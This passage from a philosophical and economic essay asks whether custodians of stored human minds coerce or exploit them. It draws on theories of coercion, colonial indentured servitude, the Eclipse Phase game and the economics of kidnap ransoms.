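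Zimmerman illustrates this with two factory owners on an island. The first kidnaps a man, abandons him on the beach, and the next day offers him a terrible job as an alternative to starving. The second finds the man there and makes the same kind of offer. Zimmerman says both exploit him but only the first coerces him. The custodian who destroyed the other copies and a thief who interrupted a planned revival both resemble the first owner, while the finder resembles the second. Zimmerman adds that a slave owner who didn't originally enslave the slave still coerces him if he stops him from getting free. By the same reasoning, somebody who buys the engineer's stolen file and keeps it from people who would revive her is coercing her.

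Zimmerman also distinguishes two sellers of penicillin. One quietly buys up the whole supply and then charges an infected patient an outrageous price. The other charges the same price after an accident destroys everybody else's stock. He is inclined to say that the first seller coerces the patient and the second only exploits him. If a war leaves one archive with the only copy of the engineer, the archive is in the second seller's position.

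But the finder, or that surviving archive, could easily start coercing the engineer. Suppose a charity offers to revive her for free if the finder lets it copy the file. If he refuses in order to protect his bargaining position, he prevents her from reaching a better situation. On Zimmerman's test, his offer to her then becomes coercive, even though its terms haven't changed.

The motive for destroying the copies may also matter. Zimmerman imagines two prosecutors who each charge a suspect with heroin trafficking and later offer a plea bargain. One brought the charge because he believed he could prove it, and the other brought it to scare the suspect into a deal. Zimmerman's intuition is that only the second prosecutor's offer is coercive. By the same reasoning, the custodian's offer to the engineer would be coercive if he wiped the other copies to gain leverage, but perhaps not if he wiped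 them to save on storage and only later realised what he could demand.

The prepaid archive is a harder case for Zimmerman. He considers a debtor who will repay an old debt only if the creditor performs a disagreeable task, and counts this as coercive because the debtor is preventing the creditor from having the money. But the prepaid archive and the finder may be doing physically the same thing, leaving a disk on a shelf. It's hard to see why the archive prevents the stored person's revival while the finder merely fails to help, unless the reason is that the archive owes it to her, which is the kind of moral fact Zimmerman wanted to avoid. He could reply that the archive took money that would have bought her a revival elsewhere, but this helps only if she could have bought one elsewhere.

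Alan Wertheimer, whose 1987 book *Coercion* is the standard work on the subject, instead makes morality part of the definition. On his account, a proposal coerces someone if refusing would leave her worse off than she ought to be and she has no reasonable choice but to give in. The prepaid archive's proposal probably meets both conditions, since many people would agree to ten years of work in order to live again. If the archive demanded that she murder someone instead, its proposal would meet only the first condition, because giving in would not be reasonable. This account helps explain which agreements should bind her. It also means that two people who disagree about what finders owe to stored minds will disagree about whether the finder coerced her, even if they agree on everything he did.

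Moralised accounts also have trouble with rightful force. A police officer who says "drop the gun or I will shoot" seems to be coercing someone, even if the threat is justified. Kiener reports that this is one reason other philosophers prefer definitions without a moral test.

Harry Frankfurt gives more weight to dependence. In one part of his account, the victim needs something that only the coercer can provide, and the coercer exploits this need. A butcher who raises his prices isn't threatening a customer unless he takes improper advantage of having the customer in his power. A stored mind depends on its custodian for everything, so on this view the finder would be coercing the engineer if his terms were bad enough, even though he did nothing to put her in that position. Zimmerman would say that Frankfurt has confused exploiting someone's lack of freedom with causing it.

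Frankfurt is better known for another condition, that a coercive threat creates a desire so strong that it moves the victim whether or not she thinks giving in is reasonable. This condition would protect the engineer less, because she might calmly compare ten years of work with never living again and sensibly choose the work. No desire would have overwhelmed her will, but she would be just as dependent on the custodian.

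Anderson (2010), in *The Enforcement Approach to Coercion*, argues that philosophers since Nozick have focused too much on the pressure a victim feels and too little on the coercer's power to stop people from acting. He treats handcuffing and imprisonment as central cases of coercion, while Nozick's account leaves them out because the prisoner doesn't choose to comply with anything.

Nozick's and Anderson's accounts differ on the sixty trial runs. Nozick holds that coercion has to succeed, so on his account the archive coerced only the run that agreed. It did not coerce the other fifty-nine, though they heard the same terms, refused, and were shut down after running only briefly. Anderson also counts attempts to constrain people that don't get the coercer what he wants. That seems to better describe what the archive was doing throughout, particularly since it chose to keep asking.

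Anderson says finding somebody trapped in a hole is very different from digging the hole and pushing them in. This distinction favours the finder, but once he starts the engineer on his own machine, he can pause her or cut her off from everyone else. Anderson gives the example of a large man and a small, unarmed woman, who can deal as equals as long as he gives her meaningful assurances that he won't use his strength. An honest finder would have to give similar assurances. For instance, he could let the engineer keep a current copy of herself with someone she trusts before he asks for her answer.

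Anderson mostly sets aside cases in which the weaker party is at fault for putting herself in the other's power. A dishonest archive's lawyer could invoke this exclusion by pointing out that the engineer chose to be stored. This would be a bad argument against someone whose alternative was permanent death, because Anderson's examples of self-inflicted weakness are people who were foolish or who are hiding their own bad behaviour, and using the only available archive is neither foolish nor a way of hiding bad behaviour.

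### Taking unfair advantage

The accounts disagree most about the finder, but he may be treating the engineer badly even if he isn't coercing her. To exploit someone is to take unfair advantage of them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Exploitation* (2001) distinguishes harmful exploitation from mutually beneficial exploitation, which leaves both sides better off than before. A finder who revives the engineer on harsh but bearable terms would be exploiting her in the mutually beneficial sense.

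One proposal can be less fair than another and yet put less pressure on the person who receives it. Zimmerman says that a proposal coerces someone only if complying is better for her than refusing by at least some threshold amount. Suppose that staying in storage is worth 0 to the engineer, a life that begins with one year of compulsory work is worth 40, and a life that begins with thirty such years is worth 2. The milder terms put her under far more pressure because she has more to lose by refusing, while the harsher terms barely pressure her. The harsher terms are worse because they leave her so little, which makes them less fair.

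John Locke discussed a similar case in *Venditio*, a short tract on prices. He thought that if anchors usually sell for £100, it is unjust to charge the captain of a ship in distress £5,000 for one just because he has to pay. Locke condemned charging one person more than the going rate because of that person's distress, but he allowed a merchant to charge more for corn in a town near famine than in one with ordinary supplies, provided the buyers could afford it. If he charged less, speculators would buy the corn and resell it at the higher price, and merchants who couldn't use good markets to cover their losses in bad ones would go out of business.

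Locke's test would let a custodian recover some real costs from the engineer. Suppose each attempt at revival costs $100,000, one in four fails, and only the people who wake up can pay. The custodian has to collect about $133,000 from each person it revives to break even. But if the engineer's work is worth $50,000 a year after her running costs, ten years of it is worth $500,000. The $367,000 difference is hard to justify by risk alone, though the custodian could fairly add something for the years it waits for its money.

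The going rate is a less useful guide to a fair price when only one archive holds a copy of the mind. The engineer can point to what other people pay for revival, just as the ship's captain can point to what other captains pay for anchors. But if every archive holds the only copy of each of its depositors, they may all charge a million dollars, and that becomes the going rate. Aquinas also relied on usual prices when he condemned sellers who used a temporary monopoly to charge more than similar goods usually cost, which doesn't help if every seller is a monopolist. For stored minds, what the custodian spends and risks seems a better guide than what other custodians charge.

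### Can a harsh revival be worse than none?

The finder has an argument that looks strong. Suppose only he can revive the engineer, and he offers to do it on harsh terms.

1. He is permitted to leave her in storage.
2. Reviving her on harsh terms would be better for her than leaving her there.
3. She consents to the terms.
4. Nobody else is worse off.
5. If one option is better for somebody than a permissible option, has her consent, and makes nobody else worse off, it can't be morally worse than the permissible one.

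If a custodian is allowed to do nothing for a stored person, it seems to follow that he does nothing wrong by reviving her on harsh terms when she wants him to.

The first premise is false for some custodians. The prepaid archive isn't permitted to leave her in storage, because she paid it to revive her. Someone who wrongly destroyed her other chances of revival probably has to make up for it, and a thief who interrupted a planned revival should at least let it go ahead. The finder's obligation depends on what revival would cost. If he could revive her for a few dollars and then hand her over to people who would support her, leaving her in storage would be like letting somebody drown to avoid getting his shoes wet. At $100,000 a person, reviving everybody in an abandoned archive of 10,000 people would cost a billion dollars, and it's much harder to believe he has to do that. Even then, he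 surely shouldn't delete the files, and he should let other people try to revive them.

The second premise could fail too. Someone in storage isn't suffering, so a sufficiently miserable life would be worse for her than staying there. The finder should also consider whether she might get a better revival later. If a harsh revival is worth 10 to her, a decent one is worth 50, and permanent storage is worth 0, she should prefer to wait whenever the chance of a decent revival later is above 20%. Unlike a living person who turns down a bad job in the hope of a better one, the engineer doesn't have to eat while she waits, although her disks may not last. The custodian could keep the original file after reviving her, and a kinder custodian might later run another copy from it, but that wouldn't give the first copy her ten years back.

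Her consent may be weaker than it looks. If the finder restarted her until one run agreed, that run's answer is weak evidence of what she wants. Agreement from a relative, or from a mind he has altered, is weaker still. But if he asks her once, tells her everything, and gives her time to think, and she says yes, objecting to her consent won't solve the puzzle.

I think the remaining premise, the fifth, is false in its general form. A landlord may leave a flat empty, but if she lets it, she may not let it with a boiler that leaks carbon monoxide, even to a tenant who would rather take the risk than sleep on the street. Similarly, the finder might be free to leave the engineer in storage, but not to revive her on terms much worse than he could easily offer.

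Blackmail raises the same difficulty for the fifth premise. Kiener's example is someone who threatens to report a person's crimes unless that person joins a clinical trial. Reporting the crimes would be legitimate, and keeping quiet might be too, but using the threat of a report to extract an unrelated favour seems wrong. The victim may even prefer the deal to a police report. An arrangement can therefore wrong someone who accepts it willingly and gains from it, because of how the other person uses her. By offering the engineer the harsh terms, the custodian uses her helplessness to make money, whereas leaving her in storage would be neglect.

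This reasoning could leave the stored person worse off. If the finder decides that he may revive her only on fair terms, and he doesn't want to offer them, she stays in storage, even though she would have preferred revival on harsh terms. This is a serious objection, but it bears more on what outsiders should forbid than on whether the finder is behaving well, since he could revive her on fair terms and refuses because he wants more. A regulator who expected a ban on harsh terms to end revivals altogether might reasonably allow them, while still thinking that the finder was taking unfair advantage. If a ban would instead push most finders towards fair terms, stored people as a group could gain from it even if a few were never revived.

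### Whether staying in storage is a harm

All of this assumes that staying in storage can be worse for the engineer than revival. Nozick's account needs that assumption too. In one of his examples, a listener says, "If you say another word, I'll turn my hearing aid off." The handout *Coercion* explains that Nozick doesn't count this as coercion, because talking to someone who has stopped listening would leave the other person no worse off than staying silent. If staying in storage can't make the engineer worse off, then even the prepaid archive isn't threatening her, although it is still breaking its promise.

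Death is usually said to harm people by depriving them of good years they would otherwise have had. Storage could deprive the engineer of such years without her ever noticing. Someone might object that storage can't harm her, because she feels no pain, boredom or fear there and doesn't know that anyone has refused to revive her. Epicurus argued similarly that death is nothing to us, because when it comes we are no longer there. But this argument would also imply that killing someone painlessly in their sleep does them no harm, which very few people believe.

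On this view, whether a custodian harms her depends again on what would have happened otherwise. A thief who stops a planned revival takes years of life from her. A finder who walks away fails to benefit her, but leaves her no worse off than if he had never come. Some philosophers think failing to help can be as bad as harming. Zimmerman replies that even if they are right, it wouldn't follow that exploitation is a form of coercion.

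If the restored mind would be a new person, nobody loses years by staying in storage, but the finder's defence is also weaker. He can no longer say that he made an existing woman better off with her consent, because the woman who consented was either the depositor, who is dead, or a copy he had already created. He can say only that he created someone whose life is worth living. Parents do that too, and few people think it entitles them to ten years of their child's labour.

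If the restored mind is the same person, storage still differs importantly from death because it can end. One more year in storage may do the engineer very little harm if she later gets the same number of good years. She might lose some friends and find her skills a little more out of date, and there is some risk to the disks. An archive could therefore postpone her revival every year, truthfully saying each time that the delay would hardly matter, and keep her in storage forever without ever announcing a refusal. Promising a revival date makes this harder, because the archive would break its word by missing that date, even if one day's delay did her almost no harm.

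## Working off the cost of revival, compared with indentured passage

A custodian who does set a revival date may also charge for the revival. If reviving the engineer costs $100,000 and she has no money, asking her to work it off doesn't sound outrageous. Europeans who couldn't afford to cross the Atlantic used to pay for the voyage with years of labour. Galenson (1981), in *The Market Evaluation of Human Capital*, describes this arrangement, indentured servitude, as a credit system. He also notes that over half of the European immigrants to the American colonies between the 1640s and the Revolution came as indentured servants, almost always voluntarily.

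The debt for a revival works in much the same way as the debt for an indentured passage. Someone spends a large sum to put a person in a position to work, and recovers the money from that work. But revival differs from a voyage, so any conclusion about stored minds drawn from indentured servitude is an inference.

### The fare and the term

Someone in England who wanted to go to the colonies but couldn't pay for the passage could sign a contract with a merchant, called an indenture, that named a colony and a number of years of service. The merchant shipped the servant across and sold the contract to a planter or farmer, who got the servant's labour and had to provide food and lodging. The buyer could resell the remaining years to somebody else. When the term ended, the servant went free and collected a final payment called freedom dues.

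Passage cost about £6 in the early seventeenth century and about £5 later. Galenson (1984), in *The Rise and Fall of Indentured Servitude in the Americas*, estimates that a full-time unskilled labourer in England earned £10 to £15 a year in 1620. A £6 fare was therefore about five to seven months' wages, yet servants in the colonial period typically signed for four years or more.

Much of the difference has an innocent explanation, even though it looks like robbery. Only what a labourer produces beyond his keep can repay a loan. The planter also had to allow for supervision, freedom dues, and the chance that the servant would die or run away before the term was up. The merchant had to cover recruiting and deaths at sea.

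Servants often served longer than they had agreed to. The usual penalty for running away was extra time, set at a multiple of the time they had been gone, although some colonies also allowed corporal or capital punishment. Servants couldn't normally marry during their terms. A woman who had a child owed her master extra time for the work she had missed. The father owed the county for the child's upkeep, and if he couldn't pay, he too served longer.

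Galenson tested whether the terms were what a competitive market would produce. All the servants borrowed roughly the same amount, so those whose work was worth more should have been able to repay it sooner and negotiate shorter terms. He looked at two collections of contracts from English courts, covering 812 people in 1683–84 and 3,187 people between 1718 and 1759. Older, skilled and literate servants got shorter terms, as did people who signed when the colonies badly needed labour.

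Prices in the colonies also suggest that merchants made little monopoly profit. The only known auction records for English servants cover 124 people from two ships, sold around 1637. The most common price was 500 pounds of tobacco, 11% more than the 450 pounds that two free passengers on one of the ships had each paid for the same voyage. Out of that difference, the merchant had to cover recruiting costs and losses from deaths.

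This is decent evidence that servants with more to offer got better terms when merchants and planters had to compete. It doesn't show how much longer the terms would have been under a single merchant, because Galenson's data come from markets he describes as normally competitive. The engineer's archive could be the only one with her file, so it might make more money from her skills without shortening her term.

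### Paying after arrival

In the eighteenth century, many German migrants to Pennsylvania instead boarded on a promise to pay after landing. If these "redemptioners" hadn't found the money within two weeks, they went into service for long enough to raise the fare.

Many German immigrants to Philadelphia avoided servitude. Galenson reports Farley Grubb's finding that, among those who arrived between 1785 and 1804, 51% of single men, 59% of single women and 35% of married adults became indentured servants.

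The redemptioner system is the closest historical parallel to an archive that revives the engineer first and bills her afterwards. A redemptioner was in a weak bargaining position because he owed the money before he had agreed to any terms of service and had already crossed an ocean. But he had two weeks in port to find a relative or someone else willing to pay. The engineer would be in the same weak position, and she could look for someone to pay only if the archive let her talk to outsiders. If it revived her, cut her off from everyone, and then declared that nobody had come forward to pay, she would be much worse off than a redemptioner.

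Indentured servitude for Europeans faded in the early nineteenth century. Galenson assumes that migrants strongly preferred saving for the voyage to indenturing themselves, since servants gave up the freedom to marry, run a business or choose where to live. If so, people would stop indenturing themselves once the fare was small compared with their wealth. Fares from Britain to the United States fell significantly in the early nineteenth century, mostly by about 1830.

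Indenture came back for Asian workers after slavery was abolished, mainly to supply labour for the Caribbean sugar islands and South America. By one estimate that Galenson cites, 775,000 Indians and Chinese went to the West Indies and South America under indenture during the nineteenth century, compared with 45.2 million free Europeans who moved to the Americas between 1846 and 1920. Indenture remained legal until 1917.

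Historians have judged this second period harshly. Hugh Tinker called his 1974 book on Indian indenture *A New System of Slavery*. Galenson points out that Asian migrants to the West Indies often seem to have chosen not to go home after they became free, which suggests that some of them preferred their new lives to their old ones. But a person can be glad to have migrated even if the years of service required were unfair.

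If the same pattern held for stored minds, cheaper revival would let most depositors avoid indenture, and those still indentured would be the people with the least money and the fewest alternatives. Unlike a poor migrant, a stored mind also can't work and save while she waits, so she can't add to her deposit, though it can grow.

### How long the engineer would work

Suppose that revival costs 100, that the engineer produces 25 a year more than her upkeep costs, and that the archive charges 10% interest. At the end of the first year she owes 110 and pays 25, leaving 85. After five years she still owes 8.4, and she finishes about four and a half months later. In general, if the debt is *C*, the yearly surplus is *S* and the interest rate is *r*, the number of years is

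*n* = −ln(1 − *rC*/*S*) / ln(1 + *r*),

which gives about 5.4 years here. Without interest it would be four. The formula has an answer only when *S* is greater than *rC*. If the yearly interest is as large as the surplus, she never gets any closer to paying off the debt.

The table changes one thing at a time.

| Change | Years to repay |
|---|---|
| None | 5.4 |
| One revival in four fails, and those who wake cover the cost | 8.0 |
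| The archive adds charges of 6.25 a year | 8.0 |
| The archive charges 20% interest | 8.8 |
| The archive raises her upkeep by 10 a year | 11.5 |
| A sole custodian charges 200 for revival | 16.9 |
| A sole custodian charges 250 for revival | Never |

Doubling the price more than triples the time she must work because so much of her work goes toward interest. The first change in the table resembles the risk of death at sea, and an honest archive might have to make it. The second change has the same effect on her but could be pure profit for the archive. She would need to see the archive's accounts to know which one had happened.

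Competition between archives would limit most of these changes before revival. After revival, she might find it much harder to switch, because she would have to move herself to another firm's machines. An archive could therefore advertise a cheap revival and make its money on upkeep. Raising upkeep by 15 a year would be enough to keep her from ever paying off the original 100.

Colonial servants had some protection from this because their terms were fixed. A planter who spent more on food couldn't claim extra years for it, although he did have a reason to serve less. Galenson also distinguishes indentures from ordinary debts because an indenture didn't end automatically when the worker had repaid the principal.

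A debt lets the engineer leave early if her daughter pays the balance or if she learns to produce more. At 50 a year, she would be free in 2.3 years. But the archive can keep adding to what she owes. A fixed term prevents that, but if her productivity doubles in the second year, the archive keeps the gain. The best contract for her would probably be a debt with a maximum term, which would free her when she had repaid the money or when the term ended, whichever came first.

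This is the most favourable version of what Hanson calls the debt arrangement, but it still assumes the arrangement is legal, and many countries have laws against debt bondage.

### Calendar years and experienced years

An indentured servant who signed for four years knew how long the term would feel, because he lived at the same speed as his master. An emulation on fast enough hardware might not know this about its own term. At 100 times human speed, it would experience 500 years in five calendar years.

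Running faster could also free her sooner. Suppose that her output and upkeep both rise in proportion to her speed, so that at 100 times human speed she produces a surplus of 2,500 per calendar year. She would pay off the debt of 100 in about fifteen days, which would feel to her like about four years. If she had signed for a fixed term of five calendar years, she would experience five centuries of work and produce a surplus of 12,500 against a debt of 100.

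Counting her term in experienced years would prevent that, but the archive could then delay her instead. If it ran her at a tenth of human speed, five experienced years would take fifty calendar years, and her daughter might be dead by then. Interest makes delay worse because it builds up in calendar time, even while the engineer is paused. If the archive paused her for ten years while charging 10%, her debt would grow from 100 to 259. The yearly interest would then be almost 26, so she could never repay the debt with a surplus of 25.

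The redemptioner's two-week grace period would have the same problem, because an engineer running at a thousandth of human speed would experience it as about twenty minutes.

A fair contract would therefore have to limit experienced time and calendar time separately, which colonial contracts didn't need to do. It could cap the years of work the revived person experiences, set a calendar date by which she must be free, and stop the interest on her debt whenever the archive pauses her.

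### Refusal and escape

The English migrant could also stay at home, so a merchant had to offer an unskilled labourer something that seemed better than a modest £10 or £15 a year in England. Some people were kidnapped and had no choice. English courts recorded servants' contracts partly to protect servants from kidnappers and partly to protect merchants from false accusations of kidnapping.

The comparison works best for terms the engineer accepts at deposit. Even then, she is weighing the archive's offer against permanent death, so she might accept terms that no migrant would have considered. Once she is stored, the archive only has to offer her something better than staying in storage.

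Migrants could also run away after they arrived, so the colonies punished running away severely. Without such penalties, contracts were expensive to enforce. Galenson mentions an attempt to revive contract labour in the United States between 1864 and 1885, and the historian Charlotte Erickson attributes its failure partly to the high cost of enforcing contracts through civil courts. An archive wouldn't have that problem, because the engineer can't run away from a machine that the archive controls. If the hardware fails, the archive can restore her from a backup.

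The risk of death and escape lengthened indentured servants' terms, because planters had to recover their losses from the servants who stayed. An archive takes less risk when it finances the revival of an engineer who can't die or leave. In a competitive market, archives would have to pass some of the saving on to her in a shorter term, but a sole custodian could keep all of it.

One colonial loan is uncomfortably close to the engineer's position. In 1640, the Barbados planter Richard Atkinson borrowed 2,000 pounds of cotton from John Batt. Galenson quotes their agreement, which let Batt take Atkinson as a servant for six years if he missed the payment, "without any further trouble or sute of law". Batt would still have had to go and get Atkinson, whereas the archive would already have the engineer if she defaulted.

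### Copies

A planter who bought a contract got the labour of one worker and had nothing left to sell when the term ended. Galenson says the essential difference between servitude and slavery was that people bought and sold the servant's labour rather than the servant.

That distinction is harder to maintain when the worker is data. To sell the engineer's contract to another firm, the archive might have to send the firm her file, and it could keep a copy. After she finished her term, the archive could also start her original file again and present the new copy with the same bill. The copy would then have to work the full term, even though the first engineer had already completed it and gone free.

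Copying also makes it unclear what anyone owes. Suppose 90 of the 100 pays for repairing and scanning a preserved brain, which the archive does only once, and setting up each running copy costs another 10. Ten copies would cost 190 altogether, or 19 each. A copy that produced a surplus of 25 a year could pay off its share in about ten months. If the archive instead charged each copy the full 100, it would collect repayments worth 1,000 after spending 190, and each copy would work for 5.4 years.

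Each copy might not know that others were working off the same debt. It would remember agreeing to pay 100, and could check the arithmetic and find it correct. To prevent this, a depositor would have to say in advance how many copies the archive may run and whether work by one reduces the debt of the others.

### Indentured refugees in *Eclipse Phase*

*Eclipse Phase*, a tabletop role-playing game by Blumenstein, Boyle and colleagues, has perhaps the most detailed fictional treatment of these contracts. It is set in a future where a war with AIs has ruined Earth and more than 400 million refugees have escaped only as uploaded minds. SF Encyclopedia's entry on the game connects the setting with science fiction that accepts the broad limits of current scientific understanding, but the game's economics are not a forecast. Its designers needed villains and things for players to do, and unfair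 revival contracts provide more of both than fair ones would.

In the official first-edition rulebook, about half of the refugees get new bodies fairly quickly because they have valuable skills or relatives who can take responsibility for them. About another 30% regain bodies during the labour shortages after the war, many by signing away their labour. Ten years after the war, slightly more than a fifth still have no body, some by choice. A few did the work but never received the reward because their employers kept delaying it or vanished.

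The largest employer, a corporate alliance called the Planetary Consortium, uses indentured workers to make Mars habitable. Blumenstein and colleagues give the usual contract as five to twenty years, but say that in practice it lasts eight to twenty-five, and sometimes longer, because the Consortium is good at adding charges. The increase from five years to eight is not much larger than the increase the engineer faces from an extra 6.25 a year. Other jobs have better terms. Refugees who run local offices for a news company usually serve three to five years and can choose both their new body and where they will live.

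The second edition keeps the basic idea. In the official *Quick-Start Rules* by Boyle, Huete and Cooper (2023), refugees work as indentured servants to afford cheap synthetic bodies.

Eclipse Phase's *Market Economies*, a longer text from the second edition's setting, is written as a conversation between characters. A cheerful promoter of capitalism says that refugees are happy to have the opportunity and can buy education, therapy or time with friends by extending their service. A former indentured worker replies that "you work or you get put back under". Time off, music, safety equipment and even the software needed for the job go on the worker's bill, with interest. Companies resell the contracts on an exchange and run workers in accelerated time.

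The same character describes a trick that would have been impossible in colonial Virginia. A week before a worker's term ends, there is an "accident", and the recent backups turn out to be corrupt. The company restores the worker from the original file. Because the contract credits each copy only with the time that copy has served, the worker has to start the whole term again, with no memory of the first. This is the character's accusation, not a rule of the game, but an ordinary-looking clause about time served would allow it. A planter lost a worker when a servant died in the last week, but this company would profit by getting more work from the restored copy.

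Fans have tried to work out the economics in more detail. In *Infugee Indenturement*, a forum thread started by Erenthia, Anders Sandberg proposed terms of one or two years for valuable experts, three to five for professionals, and five to twenty for unskilled workers. Better bodies would mean longer terms, and dangerous jobs would mean shorter ones. These numbers are unofficial, but they follow the pattern Galenson found in the colonial contracts. Sandberg also imagined charities buying contracts to free people, in competition with companies that could pay the brokers slightly more.

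Players disagreed about how badly employers could behave. In *Price of infomorph refugees*, a thread by fellowhoodlum, one player suggests that employers would keep the debt vague and the interest complicated so that most workers would never get out. Another replies that everyone in the game has an AI assistant that can do the sums, so employers probably couldn't get away with more than a few extra years. That is reasonable if a worker can show the contract to her own assistant, but an assistant wouldn't help if her employer also ran it or if she had forgotten her first five years of work.

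The player who expected employers to keep the debt vague also pointed out in fellowhoodlum's thread that escaping wouldn't really free a worker, since the owner would still have the worker's backups and the right to copy them. Another player, who had been writing an adventure about helping someone escape, said this undermined his plot. But he also wondered whether he would care, once he was out, if the company started another copy of him. This happened to the former worker in *Market Economies*. Rescuers got her out after six years, but her copy is still there working off her time.

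## Demands on families and communities, compared with hostage-taking

The escaped worker's employer could still demand a ransom from her rescuers for the copy it kept. Like any ransom demand, this would require a captive, someone who might pay, proof that the captive is alive, a price, and an exchange that both sides trust enough to complete. Nobody has yet demanded a ransom for a stored mind, so any conclusions about such demands drawn from evidence on human hostages are inferences.

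While the engineer is in storage, she isn't quite a captive. Rivera (2014), in *Coercion and Captivity*, describes captivity as a relationship in which someone controls, and benefits from controlling, a being that can direct its own movements. A stored file can't do that, but the archive can still pressure the engineer's daughter, and it can make the engineer a captive at any time by running her.

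An archive that makes demands of a daughter before restoring her mother may have to run the mother to prove that she is intact. Consultants who advise the families of kidnap victims check whether the person demanding money really has a live hostage, as the political economist Anja Shortland explains in *Kidnapping for ransom works like a market* (Good Authority, 2016). The obvious proof for the daughter would be a conversation with her mother. A kidnapper's hostage is already awake and frightened before the call, but the archive would have to wake the mother for it and might switch her off afterwards, so the daughter could reasonably decide not to ask.

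Negotiating a ransom is difficult because the family wants to know the least the kidnapper would accept, while the kidnapper uses threats to find out the most the family could pay. The archive might learn the family's limit without threats by running the engineer, asking her about their finances on some pretext, and discarding the run, but her knowledge could be forty years out of date.

Once the family has paid, nothing forces a kidnapper to release the hostage, and a freed hostage could become a witness. Payers sometimes cheat too, as when authorities hand over counterfeit money or broken equipment (Faure, 2015). An archive could likewise send the daughter a corrupted file, or send her a good one and keep a copy.

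It also matters whether the custodian has a known address. Dolnik (2003) says a kidnapping differs from a siege mainly because nobody knows where the captive and the captors are, so many siege methods don't apply. A thief with the engineer's file is like a kidnapper, whereas a registered archive is more like a building under siege. A court could send people to seize the archive's disks, although the staff might erase them first.

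### How insurers keep ransoms down

A family that quickly pays a large ransom gets its relative back but makes things worse for the next family. Shortland writes that a few very high payments in Somalia set off a boom in piracy, which ended only after a costly military intervention.

Insurers have a reason to care about the next family, because they may have to pay for that kidnapping too. Companies write or reinsure all kidnap insurance at Lloyd's of London, where about 20 firms compete for customers but follow the same negotiating rules. Their consultants bargain slowly, manage the handover of the money, and share results in confidence. Ransoms vary so much that nobody could prove in court that a negotiator had overpaid. Lloyd's can instead expel a firm that breaks the rules, and outsiders lack the information to price the insurance. Most kidnappings end with a payment of thousands or tens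 of thousands of dollars, and about 98% of insured victims of criminal kidnappers come home safely.

That record is impressive, but it concerns captors who wanted money and families whose insurers would provide it, so it tells us little about a custodian who wants the daughter's vote. High payments by governments or uninsured families also weaken the system by making it harder to hold down everyone else's ransoms, as Conversable Economist's *The Economics of Kidnap Insurance* (2017) points out.

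An insurer covering thousands of depositors would have a similar reason to bargain hard, and an archive would find it harder to wear down than one grieving daughter. But the Lloyd's system deals with hostages who leave no copy behind when they go home. A stored mind is data, which is also what ransomware holds hostage, and Shortland, Keatinge and MacColl report in *Insurance as Crime Governance* that participants in a ransomware workshop thought kidnap negotiation protocols couldn't serve as a blueprint for ransomware.

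### Whether concessions invite more kidnapping

Insurers try to pay less, while some governments say they will never pay. The main statistical case for refusing comes from *Why concessions should not be made to terrorist kidnappers* (Brandt, George and Sandler, 2016), which compared groups of countries that differed in how often their hostages' captors got concessions. The RAND paper *Does the U.S. No-Concessions Policy Deter Kidnappings of Americans?* (Jenkins, 2018) gives the percentages of cases that ended in concessions.

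| Nationality of the hostages | 1978–2000 | 2001–2013 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 23.1% | 10.7% |
| United Kingdom | 10.9% | 10.4% |
| European Union without the UK | 18.8% | 21.1% |
| Ten countries that reportedly pay | 20.2% | 23.8% |

Brandt and his co-authors modeled the number of kidnappings in each period as a random count around an underlying rate, and used the model to find dates when that rate jumped. They concluded that kidnappers' successes in negotiation encouraged 64% to 87% more kidnappings in 2001–2013, depending on the group of countries, and 26% to 57% more over 1978–2013. They also estimated that American and British policy had prevented an 87% rise in the median rate for those countries' citizens.

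These are large effects, but a jump in the rate doesn't show what caused it. Jenkins mentions that after 2001 al-Qaeda's kidnappers were operating in former French North Africa, where Europeans were easier to catch than Americans. Terrorist kidnappings of foreigners are also rare. The database he uses has 356 American victims in 47 years, or about eight a year. And kidnappers can respond to a government's policy only if they know a victim's nationality beforehand.

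Two other studies found no such pattern in who gets kidnapped. New America's *American Hostages More Likely to Remain in Captivity or Die* (2017) summarises data on 1,185 Westerners taken since 2001, and reports that citizens of countries that make concessions don't appear to be kidnapped disproportionately often. Loertscher and Milton, in a 2015 West Point study that Jenkins describes, found little sign that jihadist groups choose victims by nationality, but they did find that captors killed 47% of American hostages and 12% of other Western ones. Jenkins cautions that hatred of the United States probably explains part of this gap.

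The findings conflict less if ransoms encourage gangs to kidnap more people in general, and the gangs take whoever is nearby. Jenkins thinks the evidence that concessions encourage kidnapping is somewhat stronger than the evidence that refusing them deters it. Brazil's government freed 15 prisoners in exchange for the American ambassador in 1969. It later freed 40 for the German ambassador and 70 for the Swiss ambassador, whom guerrillas kidnapped in June and December 1970 respectively. Jenkins also thinks that catching kidnappers and breaking up their organisations does more than any policy on concessions.

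### A promise never to pay

A custodian will make a demand if the chance of payment multiplied by the ransom exceeds the cost of making the demand. Suppose a thief would spend $30,000 to steal the engineer's file and could ask her daughter for $200,000. The theft is profitable only if the chance of payment is above 15%. A policy of refusing to pay would therefore deter the thief even if families broke it one time in ten, about as often as captors of Americans got concessions after 2000.

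The archive already has her file, so it can make a demand just by writing to the daughter. If the letter costs $500 and demands $200,000, sending it is profitable on average whenever the chance of payment is above 0.25%. Even slight doubt about the family's promise not to pay would therefore make it worth sending. A 5% chance of a $1 million fine would raise that threshold to about 25%, so the risk of punishment could deter a custodian that authorities can locate much more than the family's promise would.

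Refusing to pay might deter demands better for stored minds than for travellers in one respect. A gang at a roadblock may not know who is in the car, but an archive can look up each depositor's family, insurer and policy on paying before it approaches anyone. It could then make no demands over depositors known to have a policy of refusal, but in practice they would stay in storage.

However, the archive might not believe the promise. Jenkins says kidnappers may not know about a government's policy, may not believe it, or may want something else, such as publicity. They have some reason to doubt such policies, since the United States secretly sold arms to Iran in the 1980s to get hostages out of Lebanon, and it lets families pay ransoms privately. Italy and Colombia banned ransoms for a time with little apparent effect. The engineer's deposit contract could also forbid ransom payments, but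 her daughter might pay in secret.

The archive can also wait longer than a hostage-taker, because a file needs no food or guards. If the daughter refuses to pay, the archive can ask her children, and later theirs. If four heirs in turn each had a 20% chance of paying, the chance that at least one would pay is 1 − 0.8<sup>4</sup>, or about 59%. Later generations might care less about a woman they had never met, but the archive could let them meet her.

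A kidnapper who kills his only hostage has nothing left to sell. The archive could run a copy of the engineer, hurt her while her daughter watched, and still have the original file. A family with a policy of refusing to pay might therefore have to hold out while the archive carried out many threats, and any suffering would fall on people who had never chosen that policy.

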